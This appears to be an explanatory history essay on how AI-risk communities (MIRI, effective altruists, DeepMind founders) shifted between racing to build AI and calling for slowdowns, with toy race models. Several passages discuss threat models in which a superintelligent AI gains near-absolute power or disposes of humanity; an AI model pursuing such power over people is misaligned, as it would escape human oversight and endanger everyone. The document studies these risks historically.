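# How and why AI risk communities changed their stance on speeding up AI

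## Who the AI risk communities are and what divides them on speed

The AI risk communities are overlapping groups whose members think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten human survival. They include the transhumanists of the 1990s, who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology; users of the web forum LessWrong; effective altruists; AI safety researchers; and safety-minded staff at AI companies. Since 2000, members of these groups have tried to build advanced AI before anyone else, founded and funded the companies that now lead the field, asked those companies to slow down, and called on governments to stop them. Some have done several of these things in turn.

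People who fear AI disagree about how fast to build it because they disagree about who else is building it, how long the safety problems will take to solve, and whether rivals would honour an agreement.

### The groups and how they overlap

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins its history around 1995 with the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list whose members wanted technological change to come faster. Its subscribers included a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky went on to co-found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his blogging grew into LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking. The forum was also meant to recruit people, and *The Singularity Wars*, an account of the early organisations, credits the turn to rationality with attracting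 committed researchers whom writing about AI alone had not reached.

Effective altruism began with Oxford philosophers and their friends, who wanted to find out where a donation does the most good. Their early answers included malaria nets. As the movement's leading thinkers gave more weight to future generations, preventing extinction became a higher priority, and by 2019, according to Justen, they ranked rogue AI as the most pressing problem. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It made AI risk a focus in 2016 and has since directed more than $530 million to it.

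These people work, live and invest together. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces one chain of connections. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That centre's founder, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI, went on to head safety at the US government's AI standards centre, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. The ties to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, are closer still. Justen reports that Moskovitz was a major early investor, that an Open Philanthropy programme lead sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, and that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, married one of Anthropic's co-founders and joined the company in January 2025. Coefficient Giving also funds both Transformer and Justen's employer, as both disclose, so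 some of the reporting on these ties comes from within the same network.

If fifty people in this network adopt a new view of AI speed within a year, their agreement is much weaker evidence than fifty independent judgements would be, because many of them read the same posts, rely on the same funder and share offices. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats the whole network as a single "epistemic community", a group with its own values and its own ways of producing knowledge, including forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

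Critics draw harsher conclusions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes an insular movement with roots in eugenics, and criticizes AI companies for writing their safety frameworks without democratic deliberation. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies to oppose them. A movement's origins are little evidence of whether its risk estimates are right. The complaint about closeness is harder to dismiss, because ties to the companies affect who is in a position to call for a stop.

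Many people who argue about AI belong to none of these groups. Researchers who study bias and present-day harms often distrust talk of extinction, and "effective accelerationists" want AI development free of regulation. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides.

### Capabilities, alignment, the frontier and timelines

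Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Alignment research is meant to make them pursue what their makers or users intend. The boundary is blurry because a model that reliably does what people ask is also a better product. The communities have argued for years about which category particular projects belong in.

The frontier means the most capable AI systems and the few companies that can afford to build them. According to Transformer, training one such model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Many safety researchers concluded that they had to work for those companies to study the best models.

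Timelines are estimates of how soon AI will reach some level, such as matching human experts. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that it set out to investigate four hypotheses under the slogan "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". "Soon" refers to timelines, "fast" to how abruptly the systems improve once they get close to human level, "big" to economic and social transformation, and "bad" to catastrophe.

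People who expect dangerous AI soon disagree about how to respond. Someone who expects it within three years may join a leading company, believing that any treaty would come too late, or may demand an immediate halt, believing that safety research would not be ready in time. Both conclusions are reasonable, and many people have drawn each one.

### Five stances on speed

Some people want careful developers to build advanced AI first because less careful ones will otherwise get there before them. This race argument is strongest for anyone who thinks the winner takes everything, a belief that Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call the dominance doctrine in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. (Two of the four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.) The builder need not be a company. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses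 on AI safety, lists a plan in which a well-meaning international coalition develops advanced AI first and then uses it to make the world safer. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research includes, among several possible futures, an American national project that races to superintelligence and controls everyone else's AI development.

A more modest position is to build frontier AI in order to influence how the technology develops. The company has to stay near the front but does not have to win. Justen gives the usual argument that only a frontier company can do safety research on the strongest models, set voluntary standards that rivals feel pressure to match, and give warnings that governments will believe. The argument depends heavily on whether the company would do these things when they hurt it. Carlsmith accepts much of the argument but is wary of any version that relies on Anthropic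 severely damaging its own business.

People who hold the third view care less about the overall pace of AI than about differential progress, which means protective knowledge advancing faster than dangerous technology. Carlsmith calls their goal "safety progress" and contrasts it with "capability restraint", which ranges from modest delay to an indefinite halt. He thinks both are necessary, since delay is only useful if someone uses the time to learn how to make the systems safe. Safety work may itself speed up AI, although Carlsmith thinks parts of the community have been too careful to avoid this.

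Others want developers to slow down together. They think the frontier is moving too fast and that no single developer can fix this alone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower frontier, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. The Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026), in *保安全还是保速度？* ("Protect safety or protect speed?"), pointed out that if every leading laboratory slows, the gain in safety may be large, but if only some do, their competitors can carry on. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both race than if neither does.

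The last stance is to stop. MIRI, which began as Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, proposes that countries first build an "off switch", the shared ability to monitor and restrict AI, and then use it for a long-term halt on frontier development. How attractive a halt looks depends heavily on how hard one thinks alignment is. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* finds that a global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or timelines are extremely short, but rates it the least viable of the strategies it compares.

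The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped organise a 2025 statement against superintelligence, offers a simpler division. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* he separates people who would race to superintelligence safely from those who would not race to it at all. He adds that the first group tends to favour voluntary commitments and the second binding law. The division is real, and phrases like "AI safety" can hide it, but several readers could not place themselves in either group. One wanted ambitious global coordination, with investment in safety in case it fails, but also thought that a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, calls his framing counterproductive.

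### What a company should do and what a government should do

That reader's position can be consistent, because whether all AI companies should slow down is a separate question from whether one should stop alone. When Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, he wrote that the technology has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thinks that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company, including Anthropic, would be allowed to try. But he also thinks Anthropic should not shut down unilaterally.

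One reader called the essay a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. But the two beliefs are compatible, because what the law should require of everyone is a separate question from what a single company should do while no such law exists. Carlsmith also considers a subtler objection, that each racer should follow the policy it wishes all of them would follow. He answers that some of the others intend to race ahead regardless, so Anthropic's restraint would not make them hold back.

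A person could easily hold this combination for bad reasons, though, since it lets them endorse restraint while being paid by a company in the race. It has content only if it includes a condition for leaving the race. Carlsmith says a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone, and that he wishes he were more confident that it would do so. A reader asked him what conditions would call for that.

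### A small model of the race argument

Whether joining a race helps depends on the relative sizes of its effects, which a toy model can illustrate. Nobody has measured any of the numbers in the model.

Suppose a careless developer is on course to lead, and a more careful group is deciding whether to join. Let b be the chance of catastrophe if the careless developer leads and a the chance if the careful one does. Let s be the chance that joining changes who leads, and d the risk added for everyone because AI arrives sooner. If the group stays out, the risk is b. If it joins, the risk is (1 − s)b + sa + d. Subtract one from the other, and joining lowers the risk only if

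s(b − a) > d.

If b = 30%, a = 20% and s = 0.2, the gain from joining is 0.2 × 10, or 2 percentage points. If the added risk d is 1 point, joining cuts the total risk from 30% to 29% and is right. If d is 3 points, the total risk rises to 31% and joining is wrong. Two founders could agree about how dangerous each developer is, differ by 2 points on how much risk haste adds, and reach opposite conclusions about whether to start a company.

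The careful group's estimate of its own safety matters just as much. With d at 1 point, joining stops helping once a reaches 25%, so a group that believes its risk is 20% when it is really 26% will do harm by joining, even though its own calculation favours it. People are rarely neutral judges of their own carefulness. And if several groups make this estimate, each with some error, those that join will tend to be the ones that underestimated their risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises this worry under the name "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everybody.

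The values of a and b also change once a race begins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each team's score is its capability minus its spending on safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its own safety level, and a disaster hits all teams equally. Each team gains by cutting safety, which pushes the others to cut theirs, so a group that enters the race as the careful one may no longer be careful by the time it leads. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for this sort of pressure. Participants responded to their opponent's last move and leaned more towards the unsafe option when they were behind. They were playing a stylised game, not running companies,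 but if companies behave at all similarly, a careful newcomer that pulls ahead could make the careless developer even less careful.

The inequality also leaves out the chance of an agreement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developers will agree to hold back, which would cut the risk to 5%, and that one more racer halves that chance. Staying out then means a risk of 27.5%, while joining means 27.8% even with d at 1 point, so joining no longer lowers the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so racers partly create the prisoner's dilemma that seems to force everyone to race.

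Finally, the model includes only risk to the world. People who join also get pay, shares and status whether or not the inequality holds, which gives them a motive to underestimate d. On LessWrong, a reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had already acknowledged some risk of distorted incentives, and said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave.

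### Changed minds and changed membership

Public statements, grants, career moves and company policies can all be evidence of a change in stance, but each can mislead. Tegmark notes that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, while no head of an American frontier company would sign the 2025 one. That does not show that any of them changed his mind, because only the 2025 statement asked for a prohibition. Refusals to sign are also hard to interpret. An employee of one leading company told Tegmark he would have signed if he had not feared the professional consequences, while a commenter who appeared to work at OpenAI declined because he found the wording vague and expected a ban to drive development into secrecy.

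Grants are better evidence of belief than signatures because they cost money, but they reflect the view of whoever controls the budget. Taking a new job is weaker evidence than it seems, so Carlsmith wrote thousands of words to stop people from reading his as an endorsement. Company policy shows what an organisation will commit to, but its staff may disagree.

In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, Rethink Priorities found that 42% had switched their main cause since joining. Of those, 54%, or almost a quarter of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. This is good evidence that people came to worry about different problems, but not that they changed their views on how fast AI should be developed, since a person newly worried about AI in 2019 might have applied to OpenAI or set out to oppose it.

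A community's average view can also change without any member changing their mind. In a community of 100 where 60 favour building and 40 favour slowing down, support for slowing down would rise from 40% to 67% if 20 of those who favour building left and 40 people who favour slowing down joined.

Membership changes of this size are realistic. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the communities gained eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with many people concerned mainly about jobs or concentrated power. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. People also leave. The person who shared *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum no longer identified as an effective altruist because they had concluded that most of the movement's money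 and influence was in the racing camp. Their departure left the remaining members slightly more favourable to racing on average. Others keep their views but drop the label. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety.

A survey of people who currently identify with a group cannot separate these cases. That requires earlier and later statements from the same person, ideally with their reasons. For example, a commenter on Tegmark's post used to think "let's build it before someone evil" but gave that up on realising how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky left a much longer record of his changing views, starting when he was a teenager.

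## 1996 to 2005: building AI first, and the founder who changed his mind

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote the first version of the essay *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of a mind smarter than any human, and he wanted it soon. By September 1999 he was telling a mailing list how to bring it about, and on 1 January 2000, aged twenty, he posted version 1.0 of the plan, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology of his organisation.

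### A race against nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) is enthusiastic about technology, but its central argument is about extinction. Yudkowsky predicted that if nobody intervened, weapons based on nanotechnology would destroy the world. By nanotechnology he meant machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He thought war was far more likely and far deadlier than "grey goo", the familiar worry that such machines would multiply out of control. He pictured powerful organisations rushing to develop the military uses, trying to keep them from everyone else, and turning to blackmail or attack. He argued that nanoweapons would lack the built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely. He admitted that he found it hard to visualise exactly how the descent into chaos would happen.

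To see what anyone could do about it, he estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody sped it up and none of the others came first. He put the midpoint for nanotechnology at 2010 or earlier, AI at 2020, and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. He thought AI was relatively easy to accelerate, so a determined effort might close its ten-year gap with nanotechnology, but the thirty-year gap for uploading was too large to close. He therefore concluded that a superhuman AI had to exist by 2010, and preferably by 2005 because nanotechnology might come early. He wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020.

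The remedy was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using each gain in intelligence to make the next, until it is far beyond human ability. He wanted at least one such mind to exist with enough power to prevent catastrophe.

He did not think a single team could write it in time, so he proposed to start an industry:

1. Volunteers would develop a new programming language and a basic AI architecture as open-source software, meaning that anyone could use and improve the code, as with the operating system Linux.
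2. The first product would help programmers write and debug software. Information technology made up half of American capital spending, so companies would pay for this, and an AI that understands code is a step towards one that improves its own.
3. Once companies depended on the architecture, they would contribute improvements and computing power for their own profit.
4. A funded project would then build the seed AI itself and run it on rented supercomputers.

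He estimated that starting would cost about $100,000, and that he would need $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He thought venture capital was no use because investors would insist on secrecy and the work would take too long. He also wanted demand for computer chips to stay strong so that manufacturers could afford to keep making faster ones.

Yudkowsky saw regulation as another source of delay, and he recommended opposing attempts to regulate AI and evading any that succeeded. He wanted the project to keep copies of its work offshore and be prepared to move to Australia or even China. Its programmers should be ready to work in secret, contributing code anonymously with encryption. He thought perhaps the project should be completed without becoming a public issue, if that was possible. He dreaded a board of directors that would lose its nerve when the seed AI was ready to run, or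 demand unworkable safety rules modeled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He wanted to leave such decisions to the engineers.

This is a race argument in which a technology takes the place of the careless rival. In the toy model given earlier, b (the risk if the rival wins) was very high, and a (the risk if his own side wins) hardly appeared. He wrote that life as we know it ends either when we blow ourselves up or when we invent better minds, and he didn't treat the better minds killing everyone as a separate possibility. He did consider whether uploaded humans might turn out nicer than AIs, but answered that fighting over it would only make nanotechnological war more likely, so nobody could risk being picky. If a is close to zero, almost any amount of acceleration passes the test, and the rest of the plan, including evading the law, follows fairly naturally.

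### The Singularity Institute and the first safety problem

On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. The institute, now called MIRI, campaigns for a halt, but it describes its founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, quoted in Timelines, it gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The two descriptions are compatible because "Friendly" describes the kind of AI the founders wanted, not when to build it.

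Five weeks after the founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He now thought the goal was closer, because a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed, so that a small private team could build one without an industry and without publishing its code. His first change of strategy therefore made the project more closed, for reasons unrelated to safety.

Yudkowsky took up the safety problem in June 2001 with *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The paper defined Friendly AI as AI that can make real-world plans and that benefits humans without harming them, and it required that this stay true after the AI had improved itself far past human level. He rejected the idea, familiar from films, that machines would come to resent their makers, arguing that resentment and the urge to dominate are products of human evolution and would not appear in a program by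 themselves. But an AI could still be badly designed, and he wrote that the harm from failure had no upper limit, with the future of humanity at stake.

It may seem strange that someone could write this and carry on at full speed. He had several reasons.

He expected that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours needed to build the rest of it, so a project that skipped this work would gain no great advantage. He also thought delay would increase the danger, because faster computers would make AI easier to build without obviously making it easier to build safely. With enough computing power, a lone hacker might build one, or one might arise by accident. He thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

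Yudkowsky also did not believe that anyone could stop the technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that "we" should relinquish AI and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" exists. If the democracies gave up AI, he argued, the advantage would pass to states and factions that cared less about safety. He said anyone who thought a worldwide ban was possible should first try it on nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He thought regulation would fail because legislators would choose rules that sounded strict, and no court could check whether a programmer had really understood the problem. He considered the best policy to be "selective support", which meant picking the technology you like and accelerating it.

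He worried that people would choose a policy because it offered some hope of avoiding risk altogether. In one example, the first option is a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of extinction, with a supposed 5% chance of facing none, and the second is a certain 20% risk. The first option's overall risk is 85.5%, more than four times the second's, yet it may feel better because it includes a way out. The arithmetic is right, but it favours building AI only if building AI is the 20% option, and he had no way of measuring that. His estimate that safety would take little extra work came from his own untested theory, as he acknowledged. If it took a lot, a careful project would fall behind, and most of the case for speed would have to be reworked.

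### Bostrom on which technology should come first

Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion more cautiously. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) surveyed the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential, and thought it would be misguided to put their total probability below 25%. He doubted that bans could deal with technologies of large commercial value. An imperfect ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is good enough, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal.

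He argued that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect against the dangerous ones, and called this differential technological development. For example, defences against nanotechnology should come before nanotechnology weapons, and vaccines before biological weapons. The differential progress that Carlsmith and others discuss today extends this idea to knowledge.

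Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He wrote that we will have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that getting it early would reduce other risks, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had made the same comparison in 2001, but the two men cited each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent conclusions would be. Bostrom was prepared to support force against a country that refused controls on advanced nanotechnology, but his paper has no equivalent proposal for AI.

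Simple arithmetic shows where the argument could go wrong. Suppose nanotechnology has a 40% chance of destroying humanity if it comes before superintelligence, and superintelligence has a 20% chance of doing so whenever it comes, but removes the danger from nanotechnology if it goes well. With superintelligence first, the chance of survival is 80%. With nanotechnology first, it is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Now suppose that rushing raises the risk from superintelligence to 60%, while the later version still carries 20%. Superintelligence first gives 40%, nanotechnology first still gives 48%, and the order should be reversed. That we must face a danger eventually does not make it equally dangerous on every date. (These figures are invented, and neither man published an estimate of this kind.)

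Bostrom's paper appeared in March 2002. Yudkowsky says that before the end of that year he had completely changed his estimate of what his early designs would have done.

### "I'm not ready"

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a blog post of 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997. He realised that if anyone had built them, they would have killed everyone, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. He credits this realisation to an insight into "optimization", roughly how a process steers the world towards particular outcomes. He had intended to build the designs himself, and for six years he had avoided changing his mind.

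He changed his mind because he reread his own past work with a better understanding, not because an AI had misbehaved or an experiment had failed. This was respectable evidence, because he had written the later plans with the same confidence he had in 1997, so his earlier mistakes gave him reason to doubt those plans too.

He changed his mind about risk as well as about one bad design. He had once believed that if humanity survived long enough, the Singularity would happen and would be too intelligent to go wrong. He had carefully argued for going ahead at full speed and tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake. In 2002, he writes, he saw that even a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce it. He had also been comparing himself with rivals, and he now realised that he was "not being graded on a curve". The best available project could still kill everyone, just as a bridge built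 to the best of ten designs can still fall down.

That removes one support for the race argument without refuting it. Winning with the best project may be worth a lot if that project has a decent chance of avoiding disaster, but it is worth very little if every project is almost certain to end in one. Yudkowsky had moved from the first belief to the second. His new rule was to refuse to proceed until he positively knew the ground was safe.

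He says this was hard to admit. People in the small field of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, respected those who had working code, or who were at least ready to write some once they had funding. Anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" immediately lost status, because others couldn't distinguish them from the billions of other people who didn't know how to build AGI. He thinks he avoided admitting it mostly because he had absorbed this attitude himself. He also had a financial reason to avoid it, since his institute depended on donations to a project that was supposed to create an AI.

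Ben Goertzel, another AGI researcher, doubted the supposed gap. He pointed out in the comments that trying to understand AI before building it was already called theoretical AI research, and that a fair number of academics did it. Another commenter compared Yudkowsky to a man who spends his life thinking about the great novel he will write one day. Nick Tarleton replied that this sounds more sensible if a bad novel could destroy the world. The complaint still has some force, because a researcher who never builds anything is hard to prove wrong.

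### The recollection and the documents of the time

The post is his recollection, written six years later for readers he was trying to teach to think better. It is told as a conversion story, but some of it can be checked.

Yudkowsky's account of 2001 is accurate. He says that he noticed the problem of Friendly AI that year and still did not say "stop", and *Creating Friendly AI* argues against regulation, relinquishment and delay. His memory of not believing emotionally that the project could fail is harder to judge, because in 2001 he wrote at length about failure and criticised other people for being unable to accept a risk. Both can be true, and no document could establish what he felt.

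The timing of Yudkowsky's change of mind is less clear. A commenter found a message of 9 December 2002 in which he said he would like to see organisations working on human intelligence enhancement and offered to share his ideas if someone would spend at least $100 million a year on it. He still felt that time was short, adding that humanity was not paying enough attention for that to happen and that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, kept going. The commenter could not tell whether he wrote the message before or after he changed his mind.

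In April 2003, according to Timelines, he told his mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract them. The institute also cancelled its programming language that year. Until 2007, its official purpose was still to create a self-improving AI. The longer statement adopted that year added the words "safe" and "stable", but still began with developing such an AI. In 2008, the year of the post, the institute gave a grant that helped found OpenCog, a practical attempt at AGI led by Goertzel, who was then the institute's director of research.

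The documents support a real change, but a narrower one than a reader of the post might assume. Yudkowsky no longer thought that he himself was ready to build AI, but he still intended to build it eventually and was still recruiting people for it. His organisation kept paying for someone else's code, and he was not asking the rest of the field to slow down.

### Safety before speed

Bostrom soon gave a reason to put safety first that did not depend on any particular AI design. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its speed. Safety here means the probability that advanced technology eventually lets an enormous number of people live happy lives across the reachable universe. Bostrom held this view even though every year of delay means that a vast number of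 good lives are never lived.

If the good future would last a billion years at a constant level, a year's delay would lose a billionth of its value. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of its value, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. Any delay that people could realistically cause would lose far less than that. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, writers now typically use the phrase for the value lost by failing to reach such a future, whereas Bostrom coined it for the loss from reaching it late.

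There are two ways to resist the conclusion. The first is to give special weight to people alive now. Bostrom raised this himself in 2002 but left the question open. He observed that if a good outcome has to include as many of these people as possible, a smooth transition eighty years away would count as a major disaster, because almost all of them would be dead.

The second is to point out that waiting has risks of its own, which was always the real argument for hurrying. If other dangers carry a 0.2% chance of extinction each year, ten years of delay adds about two percentage points of risk, and is only worth it if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. The young Yudkowsky had thought that the yearly danger from nanotechnology was huge and that waiting would not make AI any safer. Given those estimates, someone could accept all of *Astronomical Waste* and still agree with his plan.

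### Shane Legg's objection

The question of what to do about competitors came up again in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought Yudkowsky's new strategy was risky. He argued that anyone trying to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would be unlikely to build AGI before its competitors.

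Vladimir Nesov answered that there is no point in going faster unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. Skipping the safety work, he argued, would not produce a safe AI sooner, because the resulting AI would not be safe. Yudkowsky added that safety can't be added afterwards because it rules out most possible designs from the beginning. He argued that a researcher who keeps thinking about rivals and deadlines will never see what the problem requires, and that a lack of time does not make the problem easier.

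Legg was not persuaded. He thought Yudkowsky's group would probably have no effect on the outcome, because it was one small group among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. Most AI researchers he spoke to thought that worrying about AGI safety was nuts. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would *probably* kill us to one that almost certainly would, so he wanted to maximise the safety of whichever AGI came first.

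Another commenter argued that a developer should continue safety research until the gain in safety no longer outweighs the lower chance of finishing first. Suppose the developer's AI would have a 10% chance of being safe today and a rival's would have a 1% chance, and each is equally likely to finish first. Launching now gives a 5.5% chance of a good outcome. If another year of research would raise the developer's 10% to 20% but cut its chance of winning the race to 30%, waiting is better, at 6.7%. If the delay would cut its chance of winning to 20%, waiting gives only 4.8%, so launching now is better.

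Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about the first number. Legg assumed that some safety work would make an AI somewhat safer. Yudkowsky thought the test was pass or fail, and that an AI built on a half-finished theory was hardly better than one built on none. If your AI and your rival's would each have only a 1% chance of being safe today, finishing first now wouldn't improve the odds. Waiting until your design had a 50% chance of being safe would raise the overall chance of a safe AI to about 3.5%, even if you then had only a 5% chance of finishing first. That is still terrible, but more than three times better. One reader doubted the pass-or-fail picture and expected a range of better and worse outcomes, but in 2008 nobody had an AGI to test either view on.

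Nesov conceded that a plan with a known 1% chance of success would be worth using against near-certain doom, but he wanted to know how its supporters could tell that the 1% was more than wishful thinking. In the same thread, Carl Shulman wrote that it is not always a mistake to cut precautions because a rival is more reckless, but that the argument goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way.

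## 2006 to 2018: why people worried about AI founded DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2008, Shane Legg told Yudkowsky that a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race to AGI. He acted on that argument in 2010 by founding DeepMind, a company to build AGI, with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He was still worried about AI, and in an interview posted on LessWrong in 2011 he called it his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

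### Legg's theory and the Singularity Summit

Legg defended his doctoral thesis in June 2008. The thesis explores AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfect artificial intelligence, according to his university's notice of the defense (USI, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008). AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but researchers can use it as a standard to compare real programs with.

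With his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, Legg also defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote an agent's intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length of the shortest program that could generate the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum runs over all computable environments. Nothing in it depends on whether the rewards are for doing anything good, so a machine could score very highly and still be a disaster for everyone near it. Legg saw this, and towards the end of the thesis he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert a disaster.

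The work won Legg a $10,000 Singularity Institute prize. He moved to a neuroscience unit at University College London, where Hassabis also worked. Legg gave a talk while he was there, and the notice for it, Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence*, lists as its last topic whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a history of DeepMind, said in an interview with Mounk, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety.

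DeepMind's founders raised money through the same circles. Since 2006 the Singularity Institute had run a conference, the Singularity Summit, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis spoke there in August 2010. An article carried by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes him stalling just before the word "AGI", as if he had just noticed how ambitious it sounded. According to LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and won his backing. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2025) credits Yudkowsky with introducing them, but says he could not find out why Yudkowsky did so. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and supported the institute, also invested, and later explained that he wanted a voice for caution inside the company. Elon Musk invested too.

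People who thought AI might kill everyone supplied much of the first money for DeepMind, a company that meant to build it. Tallinn invested to gain influence. Thiel's reasons seem to have been different. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, he liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, but by late 2012 he had declined to invest more because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer rightly finds "too mainstream" a bizarre description of DeepMind in 2012.

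### Arguments inside the movement

While DeepMind was hiring, people close to the Singularity Institute were arguing about whether its own theory made sense.

In October 2010, Ben Goertzel, whose OpenCog project the institute had helped to start, published his objection in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He complained that despite its interest in rationality, the institute had never set out a clear argument for its central claim, so he had to construct one himself. In his version, an advanced AGI built without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very fast. It would then probably become a superhuman mind whose values, like those of most possible minds, don't fit human values well enough for it to keep people around. Goertzel agreed that this conclusion follows from the premises, but he did not accept them.

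Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument was fair, but his rejection of the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the argument still matters when its steps are doubtful. If each "probably" means 70%, the chance of disaster is 49%, and nobody should build a machine on those odds. Building it would be reasonable only if at least one step were very unlikely. Some readers tried to explain why one might be. One suggested that even an AI better than people at everything would gain by trading with them, as a rich country gains by trading with a poor one. Vladimir Nesov replied that in the theory of trade, the alternative to trading is leaving the other party alone, but a powerful AI could also turn the other party into something more useful.

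Holden Karnofsky, who was then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more damaging critique in 2012. Donors kept asking GiveWell to assess the institute, and in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* he declined to recommend it. He thought its arguments would make an AI catastrophe more likely if people accepted them.

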